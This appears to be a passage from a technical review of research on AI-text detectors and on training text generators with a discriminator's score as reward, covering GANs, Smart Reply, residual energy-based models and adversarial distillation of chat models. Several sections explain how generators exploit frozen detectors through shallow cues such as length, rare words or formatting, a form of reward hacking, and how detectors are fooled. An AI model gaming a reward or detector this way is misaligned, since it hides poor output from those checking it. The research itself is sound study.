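Skilled readers and detectors may share many cues, but recognising machine-generated text is different from liking it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study of poetry in which readers identified authorship correctly only 46.6% of the time and rated the machine-generated poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

Ten of Wang and colleagues' annotators chose between human and machine versions of the same texts, and preferred the human version in about half of cases. They tended to prefer it in collections where they could easily recognise it as human, and chose the machine version at least two-thirds of the time where they couldn't. Wang and colleagues suspect a bias towards human authors. The human texts may also have been better in the collections where annotators easily recognised them, since the collections ranged from student essays to Arabic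 tweets.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of detector scores with preferences. Three chatbots and writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o also produced one excerpt for each of 30 living authors after further training on that author's complete works. Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 other college-educated readers then chose the better-written excerpt from human–machine pairs, without knowing which was which. The two figures below are approximations from the published odds ratios.

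| Machine excerpts | Pangram flagged | Trained writers chose | General readers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted chatbots | 97% | about 27% | about 57% |
| GPT-4o trained on the author | 3% | 58% | 70% |

The trained writers disliked the machine excerpts that Pangram flagged and slightly preferred the ones it missed, so the detector's score followed quality as they judged it. General readers favoured the machine excerpts whether or not Pangram flagged them, though they hardly agreed with one another. Whether the score follows quality therefore depends on which group judges the text.

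Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that, with prompted chatbots, a one-unit rise in Pangram's score was associated with a reduction by a factor of about 7.5 in the odds that a trained writer would choose the excerpt for quality (coefficient −2.01). The odds were reduced by almost the same factor for machine excerpts compared with human ones (odds ratio 0.13). Pangram flagged nearly all of the machine excerpts and none of the human ones, so its score was probably little more than a label for authorship. The coefficient can't show whether the worst machine excerpts got the highest scores, which a developer would need to know to rank a generator's outputs.

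Some evidence suggests that detector scores and human judgements depend on a shared cue. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detector score and preference among trained writers, but for almost none of it after the author-specific training.

In some comparisons between models, by contrast, text from the more capable model was easier to recognise. *LLMTrace* (2025) reports that detectors did slightly better on text from models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. One of Wang and colleagues' annotators recognised 88% of the Italian news texts by a small model and 100% of those by GPT-4o. On Arabic tweets, however, GPT-4o's text was harder to recognise than a smaller model's.

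### Whether strong detectors notice bad writing

A detector that takes word order into account could respond to incoherence as well as word counts. The GPT-2 study offers some support for this. BERT's lead over the bag-of-words classifier was more than twice as large on nucleus and untruncated samples as on top-k samples, and the students also did better on the first two. BERT may have detected some of the same faults as the students, which the bag-of-words classifier missed.

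Part of this pattern, though, arises because the bag-of-words classifier was already correct on about 79% of the top-k set, which left less room for improvement. BERT's error rate was 43% lower than that classifier's on top-k text, 53% lower on nucleus samples and 49% lower on untruncated samples. These reductions are much closer together than the gains in accuracy, and they give only weak support to the idea that BERT's advantage came from detecting the faults people see.

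A detector that picks up on incoherence may treat it as a sign of human writing, as detectors trained on top-k text seemed to do with untruncated samples and random text. Incoherence is a better sign of machine text for a detector trained on untruncated samples, so whether bad writing raises or lowers a detector's score depends partly on the machine text it was trained on.

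## What a generator learns when a detector's score is its reward

A discriminator's score depends on the generator's text as much as on the human text. An ideal discriminator has unlimited examples and a network that can compute any function. Its score follows an exact formula that has no term for the quality of the text.

### The ideal discriminator

Let h(x) be the probability that people write a text x, and q(x) the probability that the generator writes it. The discriminator outputs D(x), its estimate of the chance that x is human. Training usually maximises the average of log D over human texts plus the average of log(1 − D) over an equal number of machine texts. A single text x contributes

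h(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

to this total. The contribution is highest when h(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which gives

D(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + q(x))

Hashimoto and colleagues built HUSE on the same formula. The odds D/(1 − D) are simply h/q, so a developer who uses their logarithm as the reward gives the generator log(h/q) for each text. Since h and q are both products over tokens, the reward is a sum:

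log(h/q) = Σ [log h(token | preceding text) − log q(token | preceding text)]

A token gets a positive reward if people use it at that point more often than the generator does, and a negative one if they use it less often. A word that people use twice as often as the generator does gets 0.69, whether it is a good choice or a common mistake.

Some of the experiments below use log D or 2D − 1 as the reward. With an ideal discriminator, both increase with h/q, so they rank texts in the same order. Recent systems instead train the discriminator on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each source. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ideal score is then log(h/q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so it also ranks the answers to any one prompt in that order.

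### Training on a frozen score

Suppose people complete "The soup was too" with "hot" 50% of the time, "salty" 30% and "cold" 20%. A generator has learned these probabilities perfectly but samples only from the two most likely words (top-k sampling with k = 2), so it never writes "cold".

| Next token | People (h) | Generator (q) | Ideal D | Reward, log(h/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.444 | −0.22 |
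| salty | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.444 | −0.22 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | unbounded |

"Hot" and "salty" both earn a reward of ln 0.8, because top-k sampling multiplies both probabilities by 1.25. "Cold" earns an unbounded reward because only people write it. The meaning of "cold" doesn't affect the rewards, which would be the same if the third token were a typing error that people made 20% of the time.

Suppose a developer freezes this discriminator and trains the generator on its score. The average reward is the sum of each token's probability times its reward, and nothing in that sum favours variety. The generator does best by putting all its probability on the token with the highest reward, so it would end up writing "cold" every time. The same thing happens when every reward is finite. If the generator sampled at temperature 0.5 without truncation, its probabilities would be 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105,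 and the rewards would be −0.27, 0.24 and 0.64, so "cold" would still have the highest reward.

Human passages of a few hundred tokens almost always contain at least one token outside the nucleus, which nucleus sampling would never choose. An ideal discriminator for nucleus-sampled text would therefore give an unbounded reward to any passage a human could have written that contained one such token, however dull or wrong the rest was.

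Developers often limit this effect by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original generator. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) of the new generator from the old one, the best new probabilities are proportional to

q(x) × (h(x)/q(x))^(1/β)

With β = 1, q cancels and the result is exactly h, so one round of training against a frozen ideal discriminator would make the temperature-0.5 generator imitate people perfectly. With β = 0.5 the generator would overshoot and write each of the three words a third of the time, and with β = 0.1 it would write "cold" 96% of the time. A frozen score can therefore correct a generator that stays close to its starting point, but it becomes unreliable if the generator moves far away. The top-k generator can't be repaired this way, because its probability of writing "cold" starts at zero and the penalty for raising it is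 infinite.

### A discriminator that keeps up

The natural reply is that the developer should keep updating the discriminator. If it is ideal and the developer updates it after every change to the generator, the average reward is

Σ q(x) log(h(x)/q(x)) = −KL(q‖h)

KL is never negative, and it is zero only when q and h are identical, so the generator gets the highest average reward by matching human text exactly. Suppose training has raised "cold" to 40%, with "hot" at 35% and "salty" at 25%. The rewards are now −0.69 for "cold", 0.36 for "hot" and 0.18 for "salty", which push the generator to use "cold" less often. The average reward has risen from −0.22 to −0.11, and it reaches 0 at the human proportions.

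A generator trained on a detector's score therefore doesn't have to end up writing rare words. Problems arise with real discriminators, which learn from a limited number of examples and are either frozen or lag behind the generator. Such a discriminator tends to rely on the easiest cue, and the generator can then raise its score by changing only that cue, until the discriminator catches up.

Even an ideal detector's score measures how closely text resembles human writing, rather than its quality. A generator that answered questions correctly more often than people do would lose reward for its greater accuracy.

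The ideal reward also penalizes leaving something out much less than writing something that people almost never write. Never writing "cold" lowers the top-k generator's average reward by only 0.22, whereas ordinary language-model training would count the omission as an infinite error. If a generator matched people except that 10% of the time it wrote a word with a human probability of one in a million, its average reward would be about −1.1. A generator that can't match people in everything therefore gets the most reward by dropping whatever it does badly. Its individual sentences may improve while the range of things it writes shrinks.

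### How far the detection evidence applies

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from text sampled with truncation, which excludes the least likely tokens. Adversarial training often samples without truncation, because reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of tokens that the generator samples. The detector may therefore be unable to use the lack of unlikely tokens as a cue, but it can still use drift, word frequencies, length and formatting.

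The direction of the reward can also depend on how the discriminator's training text was sampled. A discriminator trained on top-k text should reward rare words, while one trained on untruncated text from a model like GPT-2 should reward predictable ones. Readers in the study by Zhang and colleagues generally gave higher ratings to text from sampling settings that favoured predictable words. So early in adversarial training, a shallow cue could easily push the generator towards text that people like better.

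Co-training also avoids the worst transfer failures, because the discriminator keeps training on the current generator's text. A frozen discriminator scores text that becomes less like its training data with every generator update, and some detectors rate unfamiliar text, even random tokens, as more human than real writing.

Co-training would not remove collection artifacts. If only the human texts were line-wrapped, the generator would be rewarded for adding line breaks until its texts matched the human ones.

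### A discriminator for email replies

Google's Smart Reply suggests short answers to emails. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) left Smart Reply's generator unchanged and trained a discriminator to tell people's replies from the generator's. The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time. They then sampled 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails and examined which ones scored highest.

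The discriminator's scores rose strongly with length, and long replies scored well even when they were incoherent. Among replies of the same length, those with less common wording scored higher. The discriminator's top choices for one email included "Ya", whereas the generator's top choice was "Yes". "Thank you" was consistently missing from the discriminator's top choices.

Both results follow from log(h/q). The generator got lengths wrong and relied too much on stock phrases, as engineers already knew, so people wrote longer and rarer replies more often than it did. Kannan and Vinyals regard this as a partial success because the discriminator found known weaknesses without anyone specifying them, but they add that preferring rarer language doesn't mean preferring better replies.

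They also report that, at equal length, the discriminator's ranking had a correlation of −0.02 with the generator's own likelihood. This lack of correlation needn't be a fault. If the generator's probabilities were about right, h and q would rise and fall together, and their ratio would have little to do with either.

Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that people would prefer a generator that fooled the discriminator more often. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), Bruni and Fernandez later asked people whether 900 dialogue passages were real or generated, and found very low agreement between people and the discriminator.

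A generator can also fool a discriminator because the discriminator is bad. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) measures adversarial success, defined as one minus the discriminator's accuracy, and warns that a discriminator that assigns labels at random would give any generator a score of 0.5. In *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), replies sampled from an ordinary dialogue model fooled the discriminator much more often than those of any other system, but the discriminator also had trouble distinguishing them from randomly chosen replies. Their high score is therefore poor evidence that they answered the message. Two adversarially trained models beat the other baselines on adversarial success, which the paper treats as expected because their training objective closely resembled the test.

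### Adversarial training or a lower temperature?

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator and the discriminator train together. In most text GANs, the generator was first trained as an ordinary language model and then on the discriminator's reward. Many early papers reported better sentences after this second stage, but often did not measure variety.

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, tested whether lowering an ordinary model's temperature would have the same effect. In one test, the "human" text comes from a small fixed network, so researchers can calculate exactly how probable each sentence a model generates is under that network. Lower values in the table mean more probable sentences.

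| Generator | Surprise under the true source |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

All four GANs score better than the ordinary model at temperature 1 and worse at 0.4. A model that writes practically the same sentence every time gets the best score, so the score is of little use without a measure of variety.

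Caccia and colleagues scored generated news sentences with BLEU-5, which measures how much their phrases overlap with those in real news, and Self-BLEU-5, which measures how much they overlap with one another. A lower Self-BLEU-5 means more variety.

| Text | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

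The ordinary model beats LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's text is more varied, but its phrases are much less like real ones. Caccia and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of temperatures, using their own GAN, which combined features from several earlier ones. They ran 300 trials to find good settings for it, six times as many as for the ordinary model, but it still did worse at every level of variety.

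Caccia and colleagues also found that the generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. This would be expected if the discriminator had first learned that untruncated text was too surprising. An ideal discriminator would have stopped the drop at the human level, but LeakGAN's Self-BLEU-5 is more than twice that of real news, which means its samples resemble one another more. This may be partly because omissions reduce the generator's reward very little. Caccia and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of training with rewards on whole tokens, so their results are weak evidence about what a well-optimised discriminator reward would do.

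BLEU is also a flawed measure of quality. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) showed that a simple model that chooses each word using only the previous four gets almost the same BLEU-5 as real news (20.67 against 20.73 on the paper's scale), although its sentences make little sense.

Their own generator, ScratchGAN, was never trained as an ordinary language model, so it learned only from the discriminator. After each token, the discriminator estimated the probability D that the sentence so far was real, and the generator received a reward of 2D − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. In the soup example, "hot" and "salty" would each earn −0.11 and "cold" would earn 1. The bound makes the reward for the forbidden word less extreme, but it is still the highest of the three.

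ScratchGAN learned a good deal of English from the discriminator's reward alone. Its samples are roughly grammatical news sentences, though few make sense from beginning to end. Its perplexity on real news sentences was 154, compared with 42 for an ordinary model and 5,725 for random guessing. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues point out that perplexity favours the ordinary model, which is trained to minimise it and so is penalised for failing to cover any part of the training data.

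ScratchGAN did slightly better than the ordinary model on a measure that compares the average position and spread of real and generated sentences in a space where similar meanings lie close together. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a generator can learn more than local word patterns from a discriminator's reward, but it is not very strong. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used this measure to choose ScratchGAN's final version, but used perplexity to choose the ordinary model's settings. The measure is also somewhat sensitive to sentence length, though they tried to control for this.

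One result suggests that discriminators don't always find the easiest cue. In early experiments, ScratchGAN generated too few short sentences and too few long ones. The discriminator read each sentence from left to right and could in principle have tracked its length, but its reward didn't correct the problem. When the researchers added each token's position to the discriminator's input, the lengths came much closer to those of real sentences. How easy a cue is to learn depends on the network and its input, just as it depended on the tokenizer in the line-break experiments.

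### Steering summaries with a discriminator

A discriminator can also guide a generator without changing it. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, did this with summaries of news articles. At each step the program keeps a few candidate summaries, extends them, and ranks the results by

log q(summary so far) + α log D(summary so far)

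where α is the weight of the discriminator. If the second term were the log odds from an ideal discriminator, α = 1 would make the sum equal to log h, and a larger α would overshoot in the same way as a small β.

The discriminator had the article as well as the summary. It was right 65% of the time after one token and 98% after 140. A version without the article was less accurate, but it caught up quickly beyond 60 tokens, the average length of a human summary. Scialom and colleagues conclude that longer machine summaries contain mistakes that are easy to spot. Excessive length is presumably one of the cues the discriminator uses.

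The table compares a frozen discriminator with one that the researchers retrained on the summaries it had helped produce. BLEU-1 measures word overlap with a human summary. Extra length is the difference from human summaries in tokens, and extra repetition is the difference in the percentage of repeated three-word phrases.

| Weight α | BLEU-1, frozen | BLEU-1, retrained | Extra length, frozen | Extra length, retrained | Extra repetition, frozen | Extra repetition, retrained |
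|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 17.5 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 28.4 | 29.3 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 27.5 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

At a weight of 5, the frozen discriminator nearly removes the extra repetition, but word overlap with human summaries, measured by BLEU-1, falls below its level without any discriminator. This suggests that rewarding the score fixed one visible difference while making the content worse. Scialom and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation, that the search strays too far from the texts the generator can continue sensibly. The two accounts are compatible, since a generator pushed away from its usual text also produces text unlike what the frozen discriminator was trained on. Retraining the discriminator helps in most rows of the table, but at a weight of 5 the scores still fall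 below their best.

The paper reports using ten candidates at each step in these runs, but its figures for α = 0.5 are identical to those it reports elsewhere for five candidates. The comparison between weights may therefore include runs with different numbers of candidates.

With a stronger generator, UniLM, the frozen discriminator cut the extra length from 45.6 tokens to 29.8 and left ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap, almost unchanged at 42.9. The retrained discriminator cut the extra length to 16.8 and raised ROUGE-1 to 44.1. It therefore seems to have partly rewarded useful content, or at least the omission of useless content. No readers judged the summaries, so word overlap is the only evidence of their quality.

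### Reweighting a fixed generator

The clearest case of a discriminator improving text comes from Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*. They left a language model unchanged and multiplied the probability of each continuation by the odds from a discriminator:

new probability ∝ q(x) × D(x)/(1 − D(x))

With an ideal discriminator, this is h(x), the β = 1 case above. To generate text, the program draws 10,000 continuations of a passage from the language model using top-k sampling with k = 10, then picks one with probability proportional to its odds.

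On news, the base model's perplexity was 17.6. Adding a discriminator with 125 million parameters lowered it to about 14.6, while a single language model with more parameters than the two together reached only 15.7. Perplexity can fall without any benefit to readers, so Bakhtin and colleagues also showed crowd workers pairs of continuations for 333 passages.

| Comparison | Share of passages where raters preferred the reweighted text |
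|---|---|
| Smaller discriminator, against the base model | 56.3% |
| Larger discriminator, against the base model | 58.9% |
| Smaller discriminator, against the bigger language model | 57.9% |
| Larger discriminator, against the bigger language model | 59.9% |

These gains are modest but statistically significant. A discriminator that read only from left to right gave no clear improvement (52.9%), and neither did the bigger language model on its own. Raters preferred real continuations to those of the strongest reweighted model for 55.2% of passages. Reweighting also made the text harder to detect. A separate detector, trained on text from other generators, misclassified 17.8% of the base model's passages as human and 31.8% of the reweighted ones.

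Much of the improvement may come from a shallow cue, repetition. Most of the continuations that the discriminator scored as least human contained repetitions, and Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that reweighting works mainly by removing the worst samples. Readers also dislike repetition, so this cue works well as a reward even though a program can measure it just by counting.

However, the discriminator must have used more than word frequencies. Bakhtin and colleagues had already reported in *Real or Fake?* that a classifier based on token counts reached only 56% to 60% accuracy on their three corpora, while a Transformer reached 76% to 92%. The machine-written stretches were short, so there were few words to count.

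It is less clear how the machine text behind these figures was sampled. *Real or Fake?* describes top-k samples with k = 10, and the later paper gives the same accuracies for sampling at temperature 1. The detector's poor results on untruncated GPT-2 text suggest that it was trained on top-k samples. But a classifier based on total probability was barely more accurate than chance, which fits untruncated text better.

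The discriminator that improved the text is also very easy to fool. In one machine-written passage, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced five words, two of which changed "After graduating with a degree in drama" to "After Health with a degree in edited". The discriminator's score rose from clearly machine-written to undecided, while the language model's perplexity on the passage rose from 21 to 117.

Such mistakes therefore do little harm here. The language model rarely generates nonsense of this kind, so the discriminator rarely has a chance to reward it. Choosing one of 10,000 samples can make any continuation at most 10,000 times as likely as before, an average factor of about 1.26 per token over a 40-token continuation. Reinforcement learning against the same frozen score has no such limit unless the developer adds one, and could in principle lead the generator to produce such nonsense. The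 limit also has a drawback, since reweighting can only select from what the language model already writes. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that with a poor language model the method would need an impractical number of samples.

### Adversarial distillation of chat models

Recent work on large models mostly replaces the human text with a stronger model's answers. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a "teacher". If the teacher is a commercial product that returns only text, the student can imitate the teacher's answers word by word but gets no feedback on its own. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, get that feedback from a discriminator.

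Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) starts with one pass of ordinary imitation, in which the student trains on the teacher's answers. The student then answers each prompt, and a discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring layer. The student trains by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score for its answers as the reward. In the formula for the ideal score, the teacher's probability replaces h. The reward still measures only how closely an answer resembles text from a particular source, but the developer has chosen a source with better answers than the student's.

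The teacher was GPT-5 Chat, and the students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each student's answer and a reference answer, and the reported figure is the student's percentage of the two scores' total, so 50 means the scores were equal. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts, the figure was 48.7 before distillation, 49.2 after plain imitation and 50.8 after GAD. If the reference scored 8 out of 10, the last two figures would mean student scores of about 7.7 and 8.3. Human annotators also compared answers from three of the students, and in nearly every comparison GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

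Chi and colleagues then trained the student by imitation, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes through the data, froze the discriminator, and used its score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. The email discriminator of 2017 also gave higher scores to longer replies, whether or not they made sense, so length seems to be a cue that a generator can exploit at any scale. With the co-trained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

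This is the most direct comparison of frozen and co-trained discriminators on large models, and it agrees with the theory. Chi and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking with co-training. However, they chose the final version of each student by taking the highest GPT-4o score among versions with an acceptable answer length, so they evidently thought length could still be a problem. Choosing by GPT-4o score may also have inflated the final figures.

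It is unclear how much of the reward was for better answers and how much was for sounding like GPT-5 Chat. Earlier work found that classifiers could identify a chat model from its words in random order, so the discriminator had plenty of stylistic cues to use. The initial round of imitation probably removes the most obvious of these. When Chi and colleagues skipped it for the student, the score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator telling the two sources apart too easily. They also found that the GAD student shared fewer short phrases with the teacher than the purely imitating student did, although its answers scored higher, so the discriminator wasn't simply rewarding copied phrases.

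Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with other judges. The table shows averages over four sets of prompts.

| Student | Judge | Before | Imitation | GAD | GAD with earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
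| Llama, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

GAD beats imitation in every row, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. For the same Qwen answers, the margin is 0.1 under one judge and 1.9 under another. Language-model judges may share some of the teacher's stylistic preferences, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain comes from better content. Chi and colleagues' human evaluation is stronger evidence that the content improved, though the annotators may have liked the style too.

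The last column reports a test of a weakness in the argument for constant updating. A discriminator that learns only from the student's latest answers has no examples of mistakes the student has temporarily stopped making. Ma and colleagues describe a student that switches from giving false answers to refusing to answer. Training then penalises refusals, and the discriminator may lose the ability to penalise false answers just before the student returns to them. In their variant, half of the student answers used to train the discriminator come from earlier in the run.

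This changes the reward itself, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student does the opposite. The ideal reward for A is then higher than for B by log 16, or 2.77. If earlier versions of the student gave each answer half the time, mixing them in raises the student's share of A to 35%. A still gets a higher reward than B, but the difference falls to 2.01. The mixture is a compromise, because even if the student matched the teacher exactly, the ideal reward would still differ between answers. In practice, the mixture raised the scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD.

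The students' answers remained easy to recognise. In one of the Qwen runs, GAD's discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's latest one in 89% of comparisons on average. The figure dropped below half in six measurements, with a minimum of 41%, because the discriminator had fallen behind the student. The next update presumably corrected this, since in Ma and colleagues' procedure the discriminator learns from new answers before it scores them.

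An ideal discriminator would not reward a student for becoming better than its teacher, because any answer that the student gave more often than the teacher would lose reward. Yet the largest Qwen student in Chi and colleagues' study scored 52.1 on chat prompts, while its teacher, GPT-5 Chat, scored 51.7. The difference is small and could be noise, a result of choosing the best version, or a real effect of the lopsided reward. In a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, Chi and colleagues found that imitation spread the student's probability over all of the teacher's outputs, while GAD concentrated it on those the student could reproduce. A student that keeps to the teacher's most typical answers might score slightly higher on average than the teacher.
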